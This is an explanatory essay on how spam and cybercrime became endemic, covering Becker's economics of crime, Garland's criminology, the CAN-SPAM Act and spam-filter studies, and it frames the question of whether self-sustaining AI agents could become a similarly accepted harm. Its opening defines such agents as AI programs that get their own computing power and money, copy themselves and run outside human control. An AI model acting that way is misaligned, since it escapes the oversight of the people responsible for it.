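# How spam, ransomware and cybercrime became accepted background costs, and whether self-sustaining AI agents would too

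## What it means for a harm to become endemic

A harm is endemic when it persists at a more or less steady level and few people expect anyone to end it. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, goes back to the 1970s. Robocalls (automated sales and scam calls), online fraud and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) came later. Each caused alarm, and legislators, police forces or technology firms promised to end it, but all of them have become endemic. Mail providers filter spam, insurers sell cover against ransomware, and banks set money aside for fraud. The same could in principle happen with self-sustaining AI agents, which are AI programs that obtain their own computing power and money, copy themselves and run under no person's control.

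### The epidemiological meaning

Epidemiologists call an infection endemic when its overall rate neither rises nor falls. Aris Katzourakis, who studies viral evolution at Oxford, gave this definition in a 2022 comment in *Nature* on the misuse of the word. Mendoza, Hartigan-Go and colleagues (2022), in *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means*, repeat his more exact version, in which the share of people who can still catch the disease balances its basic reproduction number. That number is how many people one case would infect if everybody could catch it. If it is four, the total holds steady once only a quarter of the population can still catch the disease, because each case then leads on average to one new case.

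That balance does not limit how many people die. Malaria and tuberculosis are the usual examples. According to Mendoza and colleagues, in 2020 there were about 241 million cases of malaria and 627,000 deaths from it, while ten million people were ill with tuberculosis, of whom 1.5 million died.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the meaning of "endemic" shifted from "steady" towards "mild". Michaelis and Wass complained in *It does not matter whether COVID-19 is pandemic or endemic* that many people took the word to mean that the threat had gone, although endemic diseases often kill more people than epidemics do. Some specialists' usage shifted too. *As Omicron Takes Hold and Other New Variants Arise*, a 2022 paper, proposed calling COVID-19 endemic only once hospital admissions and deaths were low each year and stayed low without masks or closures. That may be a sensible target for a health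 ministry, but it makes mildness part of the definition, so a disease that kept killing large numbers of people at a constant rate would need another name. Ransomware could likewise settle at a steady level that included regular attacks on hospitals and still be endemic.

Mendoza and colleagues stress that policy also helps to set the level at which a disease settles. The clinical definition of disease control, which Charters and Heitman (2021) discuss in *How epidemics end*, is a reduction to a "locally acceptable level", so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. John Graunt, who analysed London's death counts in the seventeenth century, considered a plague epidemic over when plague deaths fell back to their usual number, which was above zero.

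### Three things that "accepted" can mean

People who call a harm accepted may mean that it persists, that institutions budget for it, or that the public has stopped demanding its end. The three often occur together, but not always, so evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of the others.

A harm can persist without being accepted, and officials and the public may accept it at different times. Crime in Britain had been rising since the mid-1950s when the government published a policy paper called *The War Against Crime* in 1964. *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, by the sociologist David Garland (1996), recounts that the paper showed no doubt that the state could win. By the 1990s some British police forces had stopped spending detectives' time on offences they had little chance of solving, but victims of those offences objected. Charters and Heitman describe the reverse in the Baltic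 plague of 1710–1714, when the public adjusted before the crown did. Towards the end of the plague, the Danish king was still fighting it and ordered his subjects to burn the bedding of everyone who had been sick. Many considered the epidemic over and resisted, because they had gone on using that bedding while sickness and deaths fell and could not see why they should destroy valuable goods.

Four more terms recur in discussions of such harms.

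- *Absorption* is the process by which institutions stop trying to end a harm and start budgeting for it. A supermarket absorbs shoplifting when it writes an expected loss into each year's accounts and sets its prices to cover it.
- *Containment* keeps a harm away from most people while its source carries on. A window screen keeps mosquitoes out of the bedroom while they go on breeding in the pond outside.
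- *Elimination* removes the harm from a place altogether, as the owner of the pond does by draining it.
- An *externality* is a cost that one party's choice puts on others who have no say in it. If the owner keeps the pond for her goldfish and the neighbours get the bites, the bites are an externality.

Public health has a finer scale, which Dowdle sets out in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*: control, elimination of a disease, elimination of the infection behind it, eradication and extinction. Eradication means zero cases worldwide, with no further need for control measures, and smallpox is the only human disease to have reached it. The 1998 version of *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* adds that the definitions of control and elimination hold for non-infectious diseases too, so it seems reasonable to apply them to crime. Charters and Heitman report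 that Dowdle and a colleague, Donald Hopkins, called regional eradication an "oxymoron" because nobody can control the movement of people across a region's borders. The same difficulty applies to crime committed by email or phone, because emails and phone calls cross borders far more easily than people do.

### The offender's arithmetic

Whether a crime persists depends partly on whether it pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the Chicago economist first published in 1968, assumes that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker's formula weighs the income from an offence against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. For crimes that mostly fail, such as mass-mailed fraud, it helps to add a chance of success. An offender who cares only about average returns then breaks even when

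s × G = c + p × f

where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain from a success, c the cost of one attempt (including the offender's time), p the chance of conviction per attempt and f the punishment in money terms. The attempt is worth making when the left side is larger. Dividing the right side by G gives the lowest success rate at which the crime still pays.

This table uses invented round figures to show how the condition works. The mailer sends 100 million messages a year and has a 1% chance each year of a $100,000 penalty, so the expected penalty is a thousandth of a cent per message.

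| | Burglar | Mass mailer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $0.0001 |
| Expected punishment per attempt | $400 (2% chance of $20,000) | $0.00001 |
| Gain from a success | $1,000 | $50 |
| Break-even success rate | 50% | 2.2 per million |

The burglar has to succeed every other time. The mailer can fail about 455,000 times for each success and lose nothing. (Researchers have measured the response to real spam campaigns, and those results belong with the history of filtering.)

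Now suppose 50 recipients in every million fall for the message. A million messages bring in $2,500 and cost the sender $110, including expected punishment. A filter that stops 90% of messages cuts the takings to $250, which is still more than twice the cost. Because each message is still profitable, the sender has a reason to carry on and even to send more. The campaign loses money only if the filter stops more than about 95.6% of messages. Doubling the chance of punishment has almost no effect, because it raises the cost per million only from $110 to $120. A charge of one cent per message would add $10,000 per million, far more than the campaign brings in. When attempts are nearly free, raising the cost of each one therefore deters senders far more than a modest increase in prosecutions does. A good filter can contain the harm for most users without eliminating it.

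The condition leaves out attitudes to risk, which Becker includes. He notes that judges commonly believe certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and shows that in his model, if they are right, offenders like risk. Such people might keep offending below the break-even rate.

### Becker: ending crime costs too much

The same essay offers a general reason why a society might leave some crime alone. Becker treats crime as one kind of external harm and asks, in his own "strange" phrasing of the problem, how many offences should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished. The answer is whatever number minimises the total loss to society:

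L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences. D is the net damage they do, which is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the probability of conviction. The last term is the loss to society from punishment. Its factor b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, which hurts the offender and also costs taxpayers money.

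Becker says that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could cut offences almost at will by making conviction almost certain and setting punishments above the gain from crime. But each step in that direction costs more. He also assumes that a further offence does more harm the more offences there already are, so the last few are the least damaging to leave alone. At some point the next conviction costs more than the crime it prevents, and it makes sense to stop there. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, sums this up as an optimal amount of crime.

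That amount can be zero. By the same formula, a state should deter every instance of a very damaging crime if it can catch and punish the offenders cheaply enough. So the argument justifies tolerating a crime only where enforcement is expensive relative to the damage, and it has to be made separately for each crime.

Becker points out that offenders can switch victims, so one person's precautions reduce crimes against that person much more than similar precautions by everyone would reduce total crime. A burglar deterred by a better lock may just rob a neighbour instead. In a later lecture, Becker conceded that he should have counted what potential victims spend on protecting themselves as part of the social cost of theft. If that spending rises with crime, the efficient amount of crime is lower than in his original analysis. Economists have since built similar models of how much a firm should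 spend on security.

### Garland: states that could not end crime changed the goal

Garland argues that by the mid-1990s, high crime had become "a normal social fact" in Britain, a risk that people managed much as they managed road traffic. In his account, governments had long promised their citizens security as part of what it meant to be a sovereign state, but they could no longer deliver it, and admitting it would have been politically disastrous.

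Officials adapted in several ways. They pressed people outside the state to help prevent crime, a strategy Garland calls responsibilization. For example, they persuaded car makers to build better security into their cars and encouraged insurers to give discounts in areas with Neighbourhood Watch schemes, in which residents keep an eye on each other's property. Police and prosecutors dropped minor offences or dealt with them through cautions and fixed penalties. Agencies also changed how they measured success. Whatever happened to the crime rate, police forces asked the public to judge them by how many officers they had on the beat or how many emergency calls they handled, and prisons counted the hours that inmates spent in "purposeful activity". *Crime Control and Social Order* calls the cumulative result institutional adaptation, in which the whole field of crime control gradually adjusts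 its orientation.

Elected politicians often did the opposite, with longer prison sentences and tough speeches. Garland reads this as denial, a show of force that hid the state's inability to reduce crime. Police, courts and prisons grew over the same period, and central government took on the new job of coordinating everyone else, so he doesn't think the state simply handed off its work. He doubted the strategy would succeed, because most firms pay little attention to crime until it seriously interrupts their business. He also reports the criticism that security becomes a commodity, which leaves the poorest with the most crime and the least protection.

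### What evidence would favour each

Becker mainly describes what a state should do and Garland what one state did, so both could be right. A police force that stops investigating thefts it would almost never solve is using a limited budget sensibly in Becker's terms and lowering its ambitions in Garland's, so cases like this can't decide between them.

If societies tolerate some crime for the reasons Becker gives, they should enforce more heavily against the more damaging crimes, and a harm should shrink when catching the people behind it becomes cheaper. Becker reports some support from seven major felonies in the United States, where the more damaging offences carried heavier penalties. He calls this a small amount of evidence, and admits that he has no reliable theory of how politicians decide.

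Garland's account predicts a particular order of events: a promise to end the harm, a visible failure, and then new goals that the agency can meet. It also predicts that governments will stand by measures that do not work. For example, political commitment to Neighbourhood Watch far exceeded its success in preventing crime, and the British prison-building programme began without substantial support from penal experts. Garland chose these examples himself, and they come from a single country, so they fall well short of a test. Perhaps more telling, he observes that governments had taken no major steps to shift the costs of crime onto the firms that could prevent it. Under Becker's model, the state should have taken such a step if it would have been cheap and effective.

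Crime can also hold steady even if the state is neither efficient nor defeated, because the firm that can prevent a crime may not be the one that pays for it. If the firm's customers bear most of the loss, it will spend too little on prevention, and crime can stay at a level that suits the firm but is well above the one that minimises Becker's total. Detecting this requires finding out who bears the loss and whether the firm spends more on prevention once the law makes it pay.

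## 1978 to 2005: Spam appears and US law regulates it instead of banning it

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sent one message to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the government research network that preceded the internet. It invited people on the US West Coast to see the company's new computers. Histories of email usually treat the message as the first spam. The network's managers complained because they allowed only official business on it, and for years hardly anyone tried it again. Thuerk later said the message led to millions of dollars in sales.

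Spam became a business in the 1990s. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement to more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide system of message boards. They offered help with the "green card" lottery, in which the US government gives out residence permits at random. Readers saw the same notice in every group they followed, whatever its subject, and sent so many complaints that the couple's internet provider closed their account. Canter and Siegel said they had made about $100,000 from the postings, and they published a book that taught others to advertise the same way.

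Both mailings took time to prepare but cost little to send. Senders of paper mail pay for each letter, but a bulk emailer who has paid for an internet connection can send a million messages for little more than the price of a thousand. Other people bear most of the cost, because the recipients' mail providers have to receive, store and sort everything that arrives.

Email also let senders hide their identity. *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the main US consumer protection agency), explains that the recipient's address is the only thing a sender has to give correctly. A sender can invent the return address, as on a paper envelope. Spammers also sent mail through other people's badly configured servers, and later through home computers they had infected with malicious software, which the owners rarely noticed. A network of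 such computers, run remotely by one operator, is called a botnet. Anyone who wanted to sue or prosecute a spammer therefore first had to find out who the spammer was.

### State laws and California's ban

US states began passing laws on spam in 1997, and by 2003 more than thirty had one. Most left unsolicited advertising legal but banned forged sender information or required a label such as "ADV:" in the subject line. A few went further. Delaware banned unsolicited bulk advertising in 1999, and in September 2003 California's governor, Gray Davis, signed a law banning commercial email sent from California or to a California address unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. Because an email address does not show where its owner lives, national advertisers would have had to follow California's rule almost everywhere.

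The ban was due to start on 1 January 2004, but the CAN-SPAM Act (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act) came into force that day and overrode it. President George W. Bush had signed the act on 16 December 2003.

### What CAN-SPAM requires

CAN-SPAM is an opt-out law, which means a business may send advertising to anyone until that person objects. An opt-in law, like California's, requires the business to get permission first. Under CAN-SPAM, each commercial message must explain how to refuse further mail, and the method it offers must work for at least 30 days. After a refusal, the sender has ten business days to stop and may not sell or pass on the address.

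Marketing trade groups favoured opt-out because it let honest firms approach people who were not yet customers. The Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial Email, a volunteer campaign, objected that it let every marketer email everyone once before they could refuse. The United States then had roughly 23 million businesses. If one in a hundred of them had emailed every person once a year, each person would have received about 630 advertisements a day and had to refuse each sender separately.

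Few people were likely to do that. In an October 2003 survey that the FTC later cited, 83% of adult computer users said they would delete or ignore unsolicited email from a stranger, and only 4% said they would reply or use an unsubscribe link. Many believed that unsubscribing showed spammers that an address was active. When the FTC and its partners tested more than 200 such links in 2002, most did not work, but using them did not lead to more spam.

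The Act also bars senders from forging the header (the part of a message that records who sent it and by what route) or writing a misleading subject line. An advertisement must be recognisable as one and include a physical postal address, and sexually explicit mail needs a warning label. The Act does not require a fixed label for ordinary advertising, although an "ADV:" in every subject line would have made filtering easy. Congress asked the FTC to look into such labels, and in 2005 the FTC advised that they would not strengthen enforcement, with one commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, dissenting.

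These rules were of limited use against the worst senders, who were already breaking other laws and had little reason to add a street address to their messages. FTC staff had examined more than 1,000 spam messages in 2003 and found likely false claims in about two-thirds of them. The Act created five crimes to deal with such senders, including breaking into computers to send spam and registering email accounts under false details. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, put the maximum penalties at $6 million and five years in prison.

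CAN-SPAM also pre-empted, or replaced, state laws on commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. Congress reasoned that advertisers could not tell from an email address which state's rules applied, and a representative of the data company Experian told the FTC in 2005 that complying with many different laws was impractical for legitimate senders. This is a good argument for one national rule, but not for making that rule opt-out, since a national opt-in rule would have been just as uniform.

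Finally, Congress gave the right to sue to federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers, but not to recipients. Marketers had feared a flood of lawsuits over minor slips by honest firms. Jim Cashel, a lawyer quoted in the news column *The Web* (2005), thought that either the FTC should enforce the law more or Congress should consider letting citizens sue. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), the criminologist Alex Kigerl argues that the FTC is short of money and that providers gain little from pursuing spammers, because recipients absorb most of the harm. Some providers did sue, and EarthLink won a $15.4 million judgment against one group of spammers. But if Kigerl is right, providers will sue less often than their customers would like, even though they are the firms best placed to do so.

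### Why the FTC advised against a do-not-email registry

Congress left one stronger measure open. It told the FTC to report within six months on a national do-not-email registry, an idea it took from the popular do-not-call list for telephone numbers. Virus Bulletin's *FTC says no to 'Do Not Spam'* (2004) lists the three designs that the agency studied:

- a list of individual addresses;
- a list of whole domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) whose owners did not want spam;
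- a list of individuals combined with an independent forwarding service, which would receive all unsolicited advertising and deliver it only to people who had not registered.

The FTC rejected all three. A list of working addresses would be useful to spammers, and the agency expected them to obtain it. As long as spammers could send mail anonymously, the agency would be largely unable to identify those who misused the list. The FTC (2004) therefore told Congress that a registry would fail to reduce spam and might increase it. It worried most about children, because a list that marked their addresses could help paedophiles find them.

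Most of the public comments also opposed a registry, but they are weak evidence of public opinion because more than 6,000 of the 7,147 were form letters from members of the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body. These members argued that a registry would burden legitimate businesses and do little about abusive ones. The 40 submissions from organisations, which included consumer groups as well as trade associations, are more informative, and at least 34 of them opposed a registry.

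The FTC wanted authentication first, meaning a way for the receiving mail server to check that a message comes from the domain it claims. If spam remained a serious problem after that, the agency would consider a registry again. It also acknowledged that making senders pay for email would help, since the low cost of sending was a fundamental part of the problem. Charging would have hurt bulk senders more than any other remedy, but the FTC set it aside at this point because nobody had settled who should pay, how much, or who should receive the money, and because it would have required deeper changes to how email works.

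Its case against the registry was strong with respect to criminals. But reputable firms would probably have obeyed a registry, as the realtors feared, and for their mail it could have worked much like an opt-in rule for everyone who signed up.

### Countries that chose opt-in

The European Union had already taken the opposite approach in its 2002 directive on privacy and electronic communications, which requires businesses to get a person's consent before emailing them advertising. Firms may still email existing customers about similar products if they offer an easy way to refuse. Canada passed an opt-in law in 2010 that took effect in July 2014, with penalties of up to C$10 million for companies. It would also have let recipients sue, but the government suspended that part in 2017, just before it was due to begin.

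There is little evidence that consent rules reduced spam. In 2006 the European Commission still estimated that spam made up 50% to 80% of the email addressed to users. It singled out the Netherlands, where it said a regulator with five full-time staff had cut Dutch spam by 85%. The same directive applied across the EU, so if the figure is right, enforcement probably made more difference than the wording of the rule. In Canada, the security company Cloudmark reported in 2015 that spam sent from within the country had fallen by 37% after the law took effect, and that Canadians were receiving 29% less email of all kinds. That is roughly what one would expect if domestic businesses obeyed the law and foreign spammers ignored it, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

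In 2005 the FTC cited studies from Finland and Canada that both found people receiving less spam. Finland had the EU's opt-in rule, but Canada did not pass a dedicated spam law until 2010. The decline in both countries suggests a shared cause, such as better filters.

### Most spammers ignored the Act

MX Logic, an email security company, checked a random sample of 10,000 spam messages every week during 2004. According to InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005), 97% of them broke the new CAN-SPAM Act. Compliance was lowest in July, at 0.54%, and reached 7% in December. (The FTC, citing the same company, dates the low point to January.) Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009) cites a smaller study of about 1,100 unsolicited advertisements from five email accounts, in which 14.3% complied six months after the Act took effect and 5.7% complied two years later. The two counts for mid-2004 probably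 differ so much because the researchers sampled different mail and tested for different rules, but in both, at least 85% of messages broke the law.

Well-known retailers, by contrast, mostly honored opt-out requests. In 2005 FTC staff joined the mailing lists of 100 top online retailers and then tried to leave. All offered a way to opt out, and 89% stopped sending mail when asked. MX Logic's results are compatible with this because it sampled only spam and so would have missed most mail from reputable shops. The FTC's result is weak evidence that the law changed anything, though, because the FTC said the opt-out rules codified what legitimate retailers already did.

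The amount of spam is also hard to interpret. Another security company, MessageLabs, reported that spam rose from 63% of email in late December 2003 to a peak in July 2004, then fell to 65% a year later. America Online said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but that figure counts only the spam that got past its filters. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) attributes the drop in spam reaching inboxes to better anti-spam technology, and describes further technical advances as the best hope of stopping spammers who hid their identities.

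The FTC nonetheless judged most of the Act a success. It declined to measure success by the volume of spam, which it said depended mostly on filters and spammers' tactics. Instead, it counted a provision as effective if legitimate marketers had adopted it as good practice or if it made enforcement easier. Both tests are easy to pass, and in Garland's account, British police forces had changed their measures of success in a similar way. Still, the FTC had a sound reason to disregard volume, because nobody could separate the effect of the law from that of the filters. Its press release was less careful and claimed that rigorous enforcement had deterred spammers. Mark (2005), in *FTC*, quotes Lydia Parnes, the agency's head of consumer protection, conceding that it was difficult to "parse out" credit between law and technology.

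The same FTC report suggests that consumers had come to see spam as "an acceptable nuisance", an early official statement that the public had accepted it. The evidence was two surveys by the Pew research organisation, in which the share of people annoyed by spam fell from 77% in February 2004 to 67% in January 2005. Officials had feared in 2003 that spam would make people give up email, but users had kept using it even though two-thirds were still annoyed.

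### Whether punishment reduced spam

Kigerl (2009) analysed 2,071,965 spam messages received between 1998 and 2008 at bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. He looked for a break in the monthly figures in January 2004, when the Act took effect, and found none in the amount of spam, in the share of messages with an unsubscribe option or a postal address, or in the share that appeared to come from the United States. The share with accurate subject lines fell by about nine percentage points from 81%, but this result is doubtful. The decline had started in 2002, and his software often disagreed with a human checker because it counted a subject line as accurate if any of its distinctive words also appeared in the message.

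The finding on volume is also weaker than it looks. The monthly counts swung so widely that a one-off fall of a third in January 2004 could have gone undetected. Kigerl points out that spam was growing along with the internet, which could have hidden an effect of the law. The method can only compare the years before and after the Act, although the authorities enforced the law much more in some months than in others.

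Kigerl's later doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (2014), measured enforcement month by month. It used 5,490,905 messages received in the United States between March 1998 and November 2013, and controlled for economic and technological trends. In his 2015 summary, Kigerl reports that when a month had more trials or convictions of spammers, less spam arrived the next month. Spam was also lower when spammers spent more total days in detention. Fines had no measurable effect. News articles about detained spammers were associated with more spam. He suggests this may be because the spammers spent so little time in custody that the punishment seemed trivial.

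Kigerl concludes that prison deters spammers and fines do not, since many earn enough to pay them. The mass mailer in the earlier example would have barely noticed a doubled risk of a fine, and a long prison sentence is harder to treat as a business expense. But the evidence is correlational and has other possible explanations. A spammer in jail can't send spam, so the total may fall even if nobody else is deterred. Fines may also fail because spammers never pay them. After more than 60 cases that targeted spam, the FTC named getting money out of spammers as one of three main hurdles, along with finding them and proving that they were responsible. The dissertation also compares 17 measures of spamming with 11 measures of enforcement and public attention, and about nine of the 187 combinations would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

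### What the Act was for

The Act's defenders did not expect it to end spam. Congress wrote in the Act that legislation alone could not solve the problem, and Parnes said in 2005 that neither the FTC nor Congress had ever thought the Act was "the total solution". So this case does not quite fit Garland's pattern of a failed promise followed by easier goals, because Congress set limited goals from the beginning.

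The Act was meant partly to help prosecutors, and it did. Before 2004 the FTC had no law that expressly banned forged headers, and it probably could not have required an opt-out link. Proving that a link is missing is also much easier than proving that an advertisement is fraudulent. By December 2005 the FTC had brought 20 cases, and the Justice Department, states and internet providers had brought more than 30. Peter Moshou, who had broken into a provider's computers to advertise timeshare holidays, was sentenced to a year in prison. Jason Smathers, an America Online employee who stole a database of customers' screen names and offered to sell it to a spammer, was sentenced to 15 months.

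The other goal was to give honest marketers a single set of rules. In his column *5 Years After CAN-SPAM*, security journalist Seltzer (2008) says that the Act helped "marginally" with both goals, although the spam problem had become much worse in many ways. He adds that no better law would have worked, because people will ignore the rules as long as they can make money by sending email.

That is plausible for fraudsters, who ignored CAN-SPAM and would have ignored a ban too. It is less plausible for ordinary companies, which mostly obeyed the opt-out rule and which Kigerl expects would also obey an opt-in rule. Congress's choice in 2003 therefore mattered most for mail from law-abiding businesses. Since 2004 they have been free to email advertisements to any American who has not told them to stop, and no state can require them to ask first.

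## 1997 to 2026: Filters hide spam from users without stopping the senders

In January 2004, three weeks after CAN-SPAM took effect, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. One scheme he had in mind would make the sender's computer spend several seconds on a puzzle for each message. Another would make the sender put up a small payment and lose it if the recipient rejected the message. Nothing hurts a mass mailer more than having to spend time or money on each message, but neither scheme came into general use. Mail providers relied instead on filters, which stop most spam from reaching anyone but leave it almost free to send.

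### Blocklists of sending addresses

The oldest part of this system dates from 1997, when the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing the Realtime Blackhole List, a list of numerical internet addresses that had sent or supported spam. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server checks that computer's address against such a list and can refuse the message before accepting any of it. Spammers can't easily fake this address, because the two computers need it to exchange data. Spamhaus, which started in London in 1998, became the best-known publisher of such lists.

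Spammers responded by sending through other people's computers, which had no record of sending spam. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study conducted from inside a botnet called Storm, says that blocklists drove the creation of large modern botnets. By then the lists were catching up. The researchers followed one that held between four and six million addresses at any time, and 81% of the 40,864 hijacked computers they checked appeared on it at some point. Most of those were already on the list when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of the later additions appeared within an hour and a half.

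A blocklist only protects people whose mail provider uses it. At most of the domains that Storm targeted, fewer of a computer's messages got through once it was on the list. But many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

### Statistical filters

Providers also examine the content of messages. Early filters used hand-written rules, which catch a lot of spam but also some genuine mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reports that filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his genuine messages. He considered losing a real message about ten times worse than receiving spam, so he wanted a method that blocked less genuine mail.

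His program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones, and gave every word a score between 0.01 and 0.99. The score was the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in genuine mail. Graham counted each genuine occurrence twice so that the filter would be less likely to block genuine mail. A word that occurred 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the genuine mail would therefore score 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67, instead of 0.80.

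For each new message, the program picks the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

Suppose a message contains three such words, which score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The product of the scores is 0.171. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, and their product is 0.004. The combined score is 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.004), or about 0.98. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so this message goes to the spam folder even though one of its words is more typical of genuine mail.

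The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that a message is as likely to be spam as not before the program examines its words, and that words occur independently of one another. Spam that contains "special" is more likely than other spam to contain "offer", so the program counts nearly the same evidence twice and pushes results towards 0 or 1. This matters little if the program only has to sort messages into two folders.

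Graham's filter missed fewer than five of every thousand spam messages in his own mail and lost no genuine ones. His mail was a favourable test because a programmer's mail is full of words that spammers rarely use. One advertisement got through because it happened to mention several programming languages. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he hadn't invented this kind of filter, only a version that worked well and was easy to build.

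Like Gates, he expected to end spam. Spammers can get around other barriers, he argued, but they have to deliver their message. Good filters would force them to write blander sales pitches, and fewer people would respond. The success rate would then fall below the break-even point, and sending would stop being worth the trouble. But according to Kanich and colleagues, content filters led spammers to vary the wording of every message automatically and to send even more of them.

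### Sender authentication and the bulk-sender rules

In 2004 the FTC had called for sender authentication. Three standards now provide it together:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the server that delivers a message is on a list of permitted servers that the domain's owner has published.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature to confirm that the domain named in it signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
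- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and looks up what the owner wants done with messages that fail.

A dishonest sender can still pass all three, for example by registering a domain that looks like a bank's and authenticating it. But spammers can no longer forge mail from the bank's own domain as easily, and providers can keep a record of what each domain sends.

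For years authentication was optional. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three standards from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail, act on each request within two days and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring authentication from high-volume senders to its consumer accounts.

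These private rules are stricter than CAN-SPAM, which gives senders ten business days to honor an opt-out request. They are also much easier to enforce, because a provider can refuse delivery without knowing the sender's name.

### How much the filters stopped

The FTC tested spam filters in 2005, near the end of Gates's two years. Its staff opened 50 email accounts at a provider with no spam filter and 50 at each of two providers with filters. They posted the 150 addresses on 50 websites and discussion forums where spammers might collect them.

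| Provider | Spam received in five weeks | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8,885 | n/a |
| First filter | 1,208 | 86.4% |
| Second filter | 422 | 95.2% |

An unfiltered account therefore received about five spam messages a day, and an account behind the better filter about one every four days. The test did not count genuine messages that the filters wrongly blocked. The FTC warned that the provider with the higher figure did not necessarily have better technology, because a provider can always block more spam messages by also blocking more genuine ones (Claburn, 2005). When the agency repeated the test two years later, one provider blocked 93% of spam and another 78% (FTC, 2007). Filters had not obviously improved, and the agency now worried about an "explosion" in botnets.

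Seeing less spam can't fully explain the growing tolerance that the FTC saw among users. In the early 2005 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam, but the harmful impact of unsolicited messages*, people reported getting more spam overall, though less of the pornographic kind that had annoyed them most. At the time, 52% of American internet users still called spam a big problem.

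### What a spammer earned

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know why spammers carried on. Storm's hijacked computers fetched their orders through relays, which were also hijacked computers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines to turn them into relays, then altered the orders passing through so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The experiment didn't cause anyone to receive extra spam, because Storm's computers would otherwise have fetched the same orders from other relays.

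Their largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy over 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages assigned for sending | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the copied pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

Twenty-eight people tried to make a purchase, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The copied site showed an error page at checkout, so the researchers could not tell whether all 28 would have paid. If all had paid, they would have spent $2,731.88 in total, or about $8 for every million messages.

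Filters at Gmail and Yahoo let fewer than one pharmacy message in 10,000 reach the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts, and Hotmail's let none through. The study cites a price of just under $80 per million messages for hiring someone to send spam, and assumes that the advertiser keeps about half of each sale. At those rates, the advertiser needs about 1.6 sales per million messages to break even. This campaign made 0.08, a twentieth of that.

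Yet Storm's operators kept sending. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the operators were advertising on their own account, so delivery cost them little beyond the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet. If the whole botnet had earned at the same rate and sent constantly all year, the pharmacy campaign would have taken in about $3.5 million. The researchers stress that this estimate rests on 28 purchases and warn others not to apply their rates elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that Graham was partly right, since low response rates had made this kind of spam unprofitable for anyone who had to hire a botnet, though not for those who owned one.

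Another Storm campaign sold nothing. It invited people to open an electronic postcard, which was really a program that would add their computer to the botnet. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and about one message in 265,000 led someone to run it, 47 times the success rate of the pharmacy campaign.

### Shutting down servers and bank accounts

Filters work at the receiving end. Several attempts to disrupt the senders tested whether spam depended on a choke point, a service that many offenders need but few firms supply.

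McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, rented servers to the operators of several of the largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. Security firms reported that spam worldwide fell by between half and three-quarters almost overnight. But the hijacked computers remained infected and could send spam again once they received new instructions. A few days later McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, and the operators of one botnet used the time to move its control to servers abroad. By late March 2009, Google measured as much spam as before the shutdown.

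In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues looked for a service that spammers would find harder to replace. They gathered links from almost a billion spam messages and other reports of spam, traced the web hosting and domain names behind them, and placed more than 100 test orders to see which banks handled the payments. Sellers could buy a new domain name in minutes for a few dollars and had many hosts to choose from. But three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, processed payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods in the study. Replacing one of these banks meant persuading another to accept a high-risk customer, which could take weeks.

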